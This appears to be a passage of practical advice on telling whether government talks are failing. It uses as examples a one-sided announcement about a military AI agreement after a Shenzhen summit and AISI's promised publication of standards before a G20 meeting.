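Some difference in tone between the two sides' readouts is normal, but a commitment that only one side mentions is another warning sign, as with the agreement on military AI that Scott Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit. If the other government has not repeated the commitment in its own words within a few weeks, an outsider should assume that it does not feel bound. Campaigners can apply the same check to a minister who seemed to agree with them by sending the private office a one-sentence summary of what was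 agreed and asking it to correct any mistakes.

Failing talks also tend to have nobody responsible for the next step. When the only commitment is that "both sides will continue discussions", readers can't tell whom to ask about progress. By contrast, Downing Street said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, so if nothing appears by then, readers will know that AISI missed the date. An official can test a dialogue by asking each side who has to act next and by when; if each side names the other, nobody is working on the next step.
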